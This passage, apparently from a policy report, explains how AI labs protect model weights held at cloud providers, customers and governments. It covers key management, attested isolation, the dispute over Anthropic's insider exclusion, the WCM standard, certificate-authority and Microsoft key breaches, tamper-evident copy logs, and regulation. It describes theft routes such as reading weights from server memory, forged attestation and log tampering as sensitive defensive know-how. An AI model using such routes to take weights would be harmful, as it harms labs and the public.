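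| The lab's own facility | Nothing, but the lab's own technicians have similar opportunities | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, so the court has to go to the lab |

Provider-held keys protect against a stolen or badly discarded drive, but not against the provider itself or a court that has authority over it. In early 2025, for example, Microsoft had copies of the recovery keys to three encrypted laptops in Guam and gave them to the FBI, which had a warrant.

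With customer-managed keys, the lab decides which accounts may use a key and receives a record of each use. The key stays inside the provider's HSM, so the provider's staff can't simply copy it. This improves protection against careless or dishonest individuals. But the provider writes the software that enforces the lab's rules and produces the record, so hackers who take over the key service may be able to bypass the rules and falsify the record.

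A lab can instead keep its master key in an HSM outside the cloud. Whenever the provider's storage system needs to decrypt a file, it sends the wrapped data key to the lab's key service, which unwraps it or refuses. Google can attach a reason to each request, such as customer access, maintenance, or a legal demand. The lab can then refuse every request that cites a legal demand and deal with the court itself.

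The lab has to automate these decisions. Amazon's version gives the outside key service 250 milliseconds to answer, which is too short for a custodian to approve a request with a smartcard. The provider also writes the reason given for each request, so hackers who control its systems can label theft as maintenance. If the key service fails, the lab's cloud servers can't load the model after a restart.

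The main limitation of keeping the key outside the provider's cloud is that it doesn't protect weights the provider's machine has already decrypted. Suppose a server restarts every 30 days. The lab's key service approves one request at startup, and the weights then stay readable in the server's memory until the next restart. If the lab becomes suspicious on day 3 and blocks the key, the server can keep running the model for the other 27 days. To stop it, the lab has to shut the server down or, on a platform such as Bedrock, ask the provider to do so.

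Attested isolation, which combines the confidential computing and attestation-gated key release described earlier, addresses this weakness. However, the provider is unusually well placed to defeat it, because it has the physical access and control of the operating system that the cheap attacks on server memory require.

If a court demands the weights, a provider that can't read them can hand over only encrypted files, unless the court orders it to break its own protection. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. The FBI withdrew its request after finding another way in, so the higher courts never decided whether a judge can require a company to do this.

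A lab can remove the provider by running its own facility, but it then needs its own guards, technicians and network engineers, any of whom could be corrupt. One clear advantage is that legal demands come to the lab, which can contest them, whereas an American court can forbid a cloud provider to tell its customer about a demand. The main obstacle is money, because a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion, including chips. A lab that can't afford enough of its own capacity could reserve what it has for unreleased models, which have no outside customers and are often the most dangerous.

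### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

In November 2025, a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy by running Claude in its partners' data centres. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the voluntary framework then in force, required the company to be "highly protected" against a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that the list had no exception for such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

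The critic also argued that Claude's weights had to be in many ordinary data centres, because Claude was available in so many cloud regions. A senior executive at a provider could send an espionage team to one of these data centres. Staff could alter the access records to hide the visit, or direct a new copy of the model to a machine the team controlled. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then read the weights from memory.

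The critic thought such a theft unlikely, estimating perhaps a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the policy promised protection against capable attackers, whether or not they were likely to attack. The critic mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic's security promises meant anything, and considered them unrealistically ambitious.

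The accusation was weakest for Microsoft, though the critic believed its new partnership had made the breach much worse. Anthropic initially ran Claude for Foundry customers on its own infrastructure, so their access to the model was poor evidence that Microsoft's data centres held the weights.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. According to the critic, the officer later said privately that a May 2025 amendment answered the accusation. That amendment, which Anthropic described at the time as a minor revision to a footnote, excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the policy's scope.

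A second Anthropic employee also began by saying the threat was out of scope. This employee took "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines insiders by authorised access rather than employer. The critic replied that everyone else consulted had read "insiders" as Anthropic's own staff.

The critic estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while a reader of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one person is willing is about 10% in a group of 100 and 92% in a group of 2,500. Many people in the larger group might fail if they tried, but a policy that excludes them doesn't require the lab to make sure of that.

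The second employee then narrowed the claim, explaining that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. Workers at a partner who had physical access to the machines but no such authorisation were in scope after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against these workers, but had not seen all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. The critic replied that the accusation stood because most of the executives and data centre managers in question have no authorisation.

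The critic's reading fits the text better. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and separately promised to document how models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment. That promise would have covered little if the partner's whole workforce counted as insiders. But the footnote also supports the opposite reading, because it defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which cloud technicians have. The employee could not explain why the policy used this wording.

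Even on a better reading of the policy, there is a breach only if a partner's team could take the weights. Another participant argued that it couldn't, because Amazon's Nitro servers have no administrator login and give Amazon's employees no way to reach customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had helped write a paper on the protections a data centre would need against physical attack, most of which are not standard practice.

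Both arguments have merit because they concern different attacks. Amazon hired NCC Group to review Nitro's design, particularly the interfaces that administrators use. The review is good evidence that Nitro would stop a single employee at a keyboard, but it did not test whether Nitro would stop a team with probes and management's backing. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic had additional protection against such a team, so the accusation remains unproven.

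### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic's later revisions removed the disputed text without settling the dispute. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. But the policy no longer lists the attackers that these protections have to stop, and it no longer includes the clause on partners' environments. Its discussion of malicious insiders refers to employees and contractors, but doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's technicians count as contractors.

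The August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders but not corporate espionage, so it remains unclear which group an espionage team at a cloud provider belongs to.

The new policy's change log gives Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders in 2025. The company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to get one by defeating safeguards than by stealing it. It also argued that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. This second argument depends on the narrow reading of "insider" and is much less convincing if the excluded group includes thousands of people at other companies.

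A breach would also have different consequences now. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the required standard. The original policy included a similar promise to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain scenarios that depend on its competitors, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in others. The commentator thezvi argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

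Anthropic's new policy recommends SL4 security for the whole industry, but adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models, so such a regime might cover them, and labs could eventually stop treating their cloud partners as threats. This exemption is reasonable if the main fear is that a thief will misuse the model, because a company under the regime would have to handle a stolen model safely. It does not address the risk that a dishonest employee at that company takes the weights and sells them elsewhere.

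### The providers' case

A large provider can defend its machines better than most labs could defend their own. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of its employees to do security or related work, or 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. Microsoft's engineers have far more products to protect, and in 2023 hackers who had obtained one of its signing keys read customers' email. But a lab that left the cloud would have to build from scratch the defenses that providers have developed over 20 years.

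The providers have also reduced what their own staff can do. Amazon has removed the administrator login from its servers, and its newer software for Bedrock, called Mantle, has no remote login tools and runs only signed updates. These limits matter on Bedrock because Amazon's team administers the accounts that hold the models. Without such limits, that team could install a program that copies out the weights, and Nitro would treat the program as legitimate.

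A cloud provider could lose a great deal by reading or leaking a lab's weights. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024, almost all of it from customers who trust the company not to read their data. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars, and a leak of Anthropic's models could reduce their value.

The critic of Anthropic tried to show how theft might still make sense. In the critic's hypothetical example, 30% of a provider's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights would raise the provider's chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value, and the expected loss is a tenth of the cost of exposure. The expected gain would therefore exceed the expected loss if exposure cost the company less than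 30% of its value.

A critic in the discussion replied that executives who would go to prison don't reason this way, and cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for years, at an eventual cost of more than €30 billion. The example shows that large companies sometimes commit crimes that are likely to ruin them, but not that they do so often. Everyone who carried out a theft from a business partner would also have to stay silent.

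The risk of ruin is therefore a fairly strong deterrent to a provider's management ordering a theft. It is much less of a deterrent to a technician working for a foreign intelligence service, who doesn't bear the company's losses. A lab that relies on a provider's reputation still needs protection against the provider's individual employees, and attested isolation with an outside key is the best protection currently available on rented machines.

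### Weights on customers' and governments' machines

Some customers want the model on machines they control. A bank may not want its records to leave the building, and a government may not want to depend on a foreign company that could cut it off. Since August 2025, Google has sold a version of Gemini that runs on servers with Nvidia's confidential computing at customers' own sites, including sites with no outside connection. OpenAI had already delivered o3 to Los Alamos.

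The risk of losing the weights grows with the number of sites that hold them. If a lab gives its weights to 20 customers and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. Few of these customers will have security staff comparable to a cloud provider's, and none would lose a cloud business if the weights were stolen.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for such sites. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on its purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the proposal. It sells confidential computing software, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that a deal had given it a foothold in national AI projects.

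The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights, identifies the model, and lists the software and hardware that may run it. Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest is valid, so a customer can't substitute a more permissive one. Much as in the systems described earlier, the key service releases the key only to a machine with acceptable attestation.

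The standard's main addition is a permission that expires unless the customer's machine renews it at set intervals. If it expires, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the builder withdraw a model from a customer who breaks the contract, provided the machine's protected software still works as intended.

An expiring permission is much weaker against theft. If the machine renews it every hour, a thief who gains access just after a renewal has an hour, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 terabytes in that time. Erasing the key also leaves the decrypted weights in the chips' memory unless the software erases them too. Siddique acknowledges that a state change in the Python code doesn't prove that a real machine has wiped its memory, and that anyone deploying the system needs a suitable time source.

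OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the key service and the model's software together in one ordinary program, with invented attestation reports and a placeholder key. When Siddique changed the software's measurement, or hash, to one not on the approved list, the key service refused to release the key. This shows that the rule works as written, but the demonstration used no weights or protected hardware.

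The reference software passes all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite. According to Pogorelec, the suite relies on synthetic certificates and doesn't verify a GPU's signature. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the system works with real chips, but not that it can resist the machine's owner.

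The manifest also inherits two weaknesses of attestation. Approved software may export the weights, and an attacker with a key extracted from a chip can sign false reports. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved key extraction. Key extraction is the central problem on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the server in private at any time.

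The manifest is still useful for a lab that has already decided to deliver a model to a customer. It turns contract terms into rules that a machine can check, and it should stop careless copying and theft by most of the customer's employees. But it is not a good reason to deliver a model that the lab would otherwise have kept in-house.

Weights are hardest to protect from a government that hosts them. If the site has no outside connection, the key service has to be on the site, where the government controls the building and often the staff. The lab could send its own custodians, but the government can order them to cooperate or remove them. The state has power over the site even where a foreign company operates the machines. In the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, for example, the Emirati company G42 builds the data centre for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

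A lab should therefore assume that a determined government can read any weights stored on its territory. The lab can keep its most dangerous models in its own facilities and give the government remote access over a dedicated encrypted link. If the government insists on a local copy, the lab can offer an older model that it could tolerate losing.

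## What do the failures of certificate authorities and cloud signing keys teach?

A lab that places its weights with cloud providers, customers or governments depends on them to guard the weights well. Certificate authorities (CAs) and cloud companies have long depended on partners, sealed hardware and auditors in the same way, and investigators have reconstructed several of their worst failures. These organisations already had many of the protections that labs now use for weights, including HSMs, guarded rooms and approval by a second person.

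### Comodo and the partner's account

Many certificate authorities have relied on partner companies to check that a customer controls a website before issuing a certificate. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into a user account at one of Comodo's partners, created a new login and ordered nine certificates. Their targets included login and email pages at Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Skype (Comodo, 2011). An attacker who has a false certificate and can redirect a victim's traffic can pose as the real site and collect passwords.

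Comodo issued the certificates between 6 and 8 that evening, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), and an internal check caught the attack almost immediately. Comodo revoked all nine. It knows that the attacker received at least one, but its servers already reported that certificate as revoked when somebody first tested it. The attacker never reached Comodo's own systems or the keys in its HSMs.

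Comodo had signed the nine false certificates directly with a root key. If it had used a separate issuing key for this partner, browser makers could have cut the partner off by rejecting that key. Instead, they had to block the certificates one by one.

A lab's partners can be the weak point too, as contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview showed. Comodo recovered within hours because it could revoke what the attacker had obtained, but a lab can't revoke stolen weights, so a check that runs after delivery is too late. The lab has to limit in advance how many copies each partner's account can request and which machines can receive them. It can also encrypt each partner's copy with a different data key, which lets it cut off one partner without interrupting the others.

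### DigiNotar and the keys that stayed in the HSM

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, kept its main servers and an HSM in an inner room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN. A second person had to approve each certificate request. An intruder nevertheless issued at least 531 false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the investigation by the security company Fox-IT, first at DigiNotar's request and then for the Dutch government.

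1. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software.
2. By 1 July the intruder had passed through the office network to the secure network, which had no direct connection to the internet, by relaying traffic through machines already under their control.
3. On 10 July, after a week of failed attempts, the intruder issued 283 false certificates.
4. On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired a broken daily test that compared issued certificates with office records, and it revealed certificates that nobody had ordered. They revoked the ones they found and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem.
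5. On 4 August somebody began using a certificate they had missed, for google.com, to intercept traffic on a large scale. The victims used about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.
6. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser, which makes an extra check on Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after issuing it.
7. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

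The investigators found no sign that the intruder had taken a key out of the HSM. The intruder didn't need to, because DigiNotar's software automatically signed any request it received while the relevant key was active. Staff activated a key with a smartcard and a PIN, and most of the CA servers, including the one for DigiNotar's root, had active keys during the intrusion. The second person gave approval in a separate office program, so an intruder who controlled the CA servers could skip that step.

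The intruder took over all eight CA servers, but the smartcard for one of them, which managed certificates for card payments, reportedly stayed in a vault the whole time. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no activity in that server's logs for that period. The logs alone are weak evidence, but the HSM could not have signed anything without the card.

DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers the intruder broke into, and the intruder tampered with them, so the company couldn't tell how many false certificates existed. When it tried to revoke the one for google.com, its software had no record of the serial number, so staff had to create another certificate with the same number and revoke that. Because some false certificates might look identical to genuine ones, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

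An HSM that guards the master key to a lab's weights has the same weakness, so it should verify the approvals itself. If it trusts a separate program to check them, an intruder only needs to imitate that program.

The consequences would also be worse for weights. DigiNotar's intruder could not sign any more certificates after losing access to the servers, but an intruder who obtained a model's data key could keep the key.

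### Symantec and the missing audits

DigiNotar held a certificate of compliance with European standards, issued eight months before the intruder first succeeded. Audits also missed problems for years at Symantec, a far larger CA whose certificates made up more than 30% of those valid in January 2015.

In September 2015 Google discovered a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, as SecurityWeek reported. It came from Thawte, one of Symantec's brands. Symantec said its staff had created it for internal testing, and a first audit found 23 such certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found more in a few minutes by searching public records. A second audit found another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

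In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, drew attention to suspicious certificates from CrossCert, one of Symantec's partners. Google concluded that Symantec had allowed at least four outside organisations to have certificates issued and had not supervised them properly. As Google asked more questions, the number of certificates under scrutiny grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec replied that the larger figure was "exaggerated and misleading" (The Hacker News, 2017). Many of the 30,000 may have contained correct information, but a certificate is of little use if nobody can confirm that its information was properly checked.

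Symantec's partners needed their own audits. Symantec's auditor, KPMG, reviewed the reports the partners submitted, but Symantec later admitted that neither it nor KPMG had noticed that some of the required audits were missing. To notice this, KPMG needed a complete list of the reports it should have received.

Google stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set April 2018 for the older ones and October 2018 for nearly all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority, instead of rebuilding it. The removal took 19 months from Google's first proposal, whereas browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within days. Website owners still complained that Google was punishing them for Symantec's mistakes.

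An auditor of weight security could make KPMG's mistake by asking for a list of weight stores and testing the controls on each listed store. The lab might pass even if a researcher's server held a forgotten checkpoint. The auditor should also pick machines at random and search them for weights. Banerjee and Aarne propose a tougher test, in which government intelligence teams try to break into labs' systems. A successful break-in would prove that a weakness can be exploited, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the lab could stop a better-funded attacker.

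### Microsoft and the key from 2016

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group read the email of senior American officials using a key that Microsoft had created seven years earlier. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts.

When a user logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft signs a token, a digital pass that the mail servers accept in place of the password. Microsoft had planned to retire one of its signing keys for consumer accounts in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand, and stopped changing them after a manual change contributed to a major outage that year. Staff received no automatic warning about the age of the keys still in use.

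By May 2023 the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, was using the 2016 key to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to access company and government mailboxes too. The group got into accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

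The State Department discovered the intrusion in June because its analysts had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert depended on a detailed log that Microsoft sold at extra cost, and few if any other victims had bought it. Microsoft invalidated the key within about ten days of the department's call.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, ranging from a quantum computer to an insider who stole it at its creation. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in 2021 and left the key in a diagnostic file, which the group reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a diagnostic file containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but didn't correct its public account until March 2024. By the end of the board's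 review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the theft would have been harmless by 2023, however it happened. Retiring a model doesn't make stolen weights harmless, so a lab has to delete old copies before they can be stolen, and it needs an alarm for any copy kept past its deletion date. Old copies also tend to be on old systems. Microsoft had automated key changes for its business customers but hadn't yet done so for the consumer system, whose design was more than 20 years old. A checkpoint from 2023 may be on storage that a lab set up before it introduced two-person approval. Each time the lab tightens its rules, it should apply them to old copies or delete those copies.

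Microsoft learned that its signing key had been stolen because the thieves used it against a customer with good logs. Microsoft itself no longer had the logs it needed to trace the theft. After a theft of weights, the lab's own records may be the only evidence, so the lab should keep them for as long as the weights are worth stealing, perhaps for decades.

### What reformed the certificate system

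Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google's engineers devised after the DigiNotar affair, has made false certificates much harder to hide. A CA submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to publish it, normally within a day. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't order. Google caught Symantec through these logs in 2015. With them, Google could have noticed DigiNotar's false certificate in about a day, instead of seven weeks.

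Labs can't simply copy this system, because browsers reject unlogged certificates but a thief can still run model weights that were never logged. Website owners also have a reason to read the certificate logs and can recognise a false entry, whereas only the lab knows which copies of its weights it ordered. A log of weights therefore needs a key service that releases a key only when there is a log entry, and a reader outside the lab who has the right to inspect the entries.

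Browser makers also require CAs to publish a report on every incident, with a timeline, the underlying cause and dates for the repairs. Anyone can question the CA in public, and other CAs can fix the same fault before it causes harm. In 2024 Google cited years of poor incident reports when it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA.

A lab's report on stolen weights might reveal a flaw that others could still exploit, so the lab could report confidentially and publish after fixing the flaw. An independent body should check the published version, since Microsoft left its mistaken account uncorrected for six months. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have done this for American labs, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

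Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from certificates that still go wrong. In 2015 a CA could issue a website certificate valid for more than three years. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in 2029. In 2017 Google proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's certificates so that any further false ones would do harm for nine months at most. It also wanted every website to be able to leave a failing CA within that time. A lab can set similar limits on credentials and on each machine's permission to hold a copy of the weights. Someone then has to justify every copy regularly, which should expose the ones nobody needs.

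Browsers can enforce the other reforms because they can remove a CA, and a CA that browsers don't trust has almost nothing to sell. No organisation has comparable power over labs. Cloud providers could refuse to host a careless lab's models, but they earn money from labs and in some cases own shares in them. Customers could leave, but most can't judge how well a lab guards its weights. Governments can set conditions for their own contracts, and a regulator can restrict sales.

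A regulator that tried to shut out a large lab would face the difficulty Google faced with Symantec, because millions of people and businesses would lose a service they rely on. The regulator could start with a narrower penalty, such as forbidding the lab to place new models at a site that has failed an inspection, which would put pressure on the lab without interrupting existing services.

### A log of copies that nobody can quietly rewrite

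A lab can make its log tamper-evident by linking each entry to the one before it. If e is an entry, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the lab calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later value of h. If the lab gives the latest value to an outsider each day, it can't alter the earlier entries without the outsider finding out.

Checking one entry in this chain means recalculating every later value. Certificate Transparency logs avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash at each level. A lab that releases 330 keys a day would log about 120,000 releases a year, and a proof for any of them would need only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

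For weights, the log could work as follows.

1. A machine or employee requests a copy of a model or the key to one. The lab writes an entry with the model, the file's hash, the destination, the reason, the approvers and an expiry date.
2. A log server, run by a team that doesn't manage the weights, adds the entry and returns a signed receipt.
3. The HSM checks the receipt and the approvals before it unwraps the data key. Without a receipt, it refuses.
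4. When staff erase the copy, they add a closing entry. The system raises an alarm for any copy that has expired without one.
5. Every night, another program searches the lab's storage and servers for weights and compares what it finds with the open entries. It logs each search as well, so that security staff notice if the searches stop.

The nightly search serves the same purpose as the test that finally exposed DigiNotar's false certificates. That test had been out of order while the intruder was issuing them. Each day, the lab should send the log's final hash to at least two outside organisations and have them check that their hashes match. Otherwise an insider could keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each organisation.

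DigiNotar's logs couldn't prove that nothing else had happened, because the intruder could delete entries. A tamper-evident log solves that problem but records only the events sent to it. If an intruder takes over a server running a model and copies the weights from its memory, the log will show only one ordinary, approved key release. The lab still needs egress limits and monitoring to catch this.

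### What outsiders could see

Publishing the entries themselves would help thieves. Attackers already search Certificate Transparency logs for the names of new servers, and a public list of weight copies would show them where to break in. The lab can instead give different readers different parts of the record.

| Information | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The log's hash for each day | Everyone | It commits the lab to one version of events without revealing any of them |
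| Unexplained copies found and emergency overrides used, as quarterly totals | Everyone, after a delay | Bad results put pressure on the lab, and old totals are of little use to a thief |
| The number of copies at each provider and site | The auditor and the regulator | They need it to choose what to inspect, but a thief could use it to choose a target |
| Individual entries, with codes in place of names | The auditor, on the lab's premises | The auditor can test samples without taking away a copy that somebody might steal |
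| Approvers' names, egress limits and alarm settings | The lab's security staff, and investigators after an incident | A foreign service could use them to choose recruits or plan a theft |

The lab should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider who obtained an entry's hash could guess the entry's contents, such as a model's name and a known data centre, and hash each guess until one matched.

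Random inspections can reveal widespread carelessness at a lab, but they are a poor way to find a single copy hidden by an insider. Suppose a lab has 10,000 machines and 1% of them hold copies of the weights that are missing from the log. An auditor who searches 300 machines at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those copies. If an insider has hidden a single copy on one machine, the same search has only a 3% chance of finding it.

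### Who can penalise a lab

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest duties. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models and the buildings and equipment that hold them. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

The code covers weights that a company hasn't published. Companies that follow it keep a register of every device and location where they store these weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and transit with at least 256-bit security. They store the encryption keys in a Trusted Platform Module (a small security chip in a server) or use another method that achieves the same aim. They must plan for insiders as well as outside criminals, though each company defines its own security goal. The protection has to last until the company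 publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has retired the model. If somebody steals the weights, the company has five days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The largest developers have to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, though they may leave out details that would weaken their security. The law doesn't require particular protections or an outside audit. The state can penalise a lab for breaking its own framework, which gives the lab a reason to write a vague one.

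The Californian law also leaves a gap in reporting, because a lab has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A foreign state could therefore copy a lab's best model and use it quietly for years without the lab having to report the theft under that provision.

Voluntary commitments fill some of the gaps. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, recommends encrypting weights, requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks and considering independent audits even where the law does not require them. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026.

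| Text | Outside check on weight security | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | None required | A court, if the state's attorney general sues, up to $1 million per violation |
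| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Independent audits, as an option | Nobody |

For a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation would equal about ten minutes of the lab's revenue. The Commission has had the power to fine these companies only since August 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it will use that power over weight security.

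The accord's auditors will start at a disadvantage because the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds also run frontier models, are not among the six companies. Until the standards are ready, the auditors could usefully count the copies of each model, including those at cloud providers, and compare the total with the lab's records.
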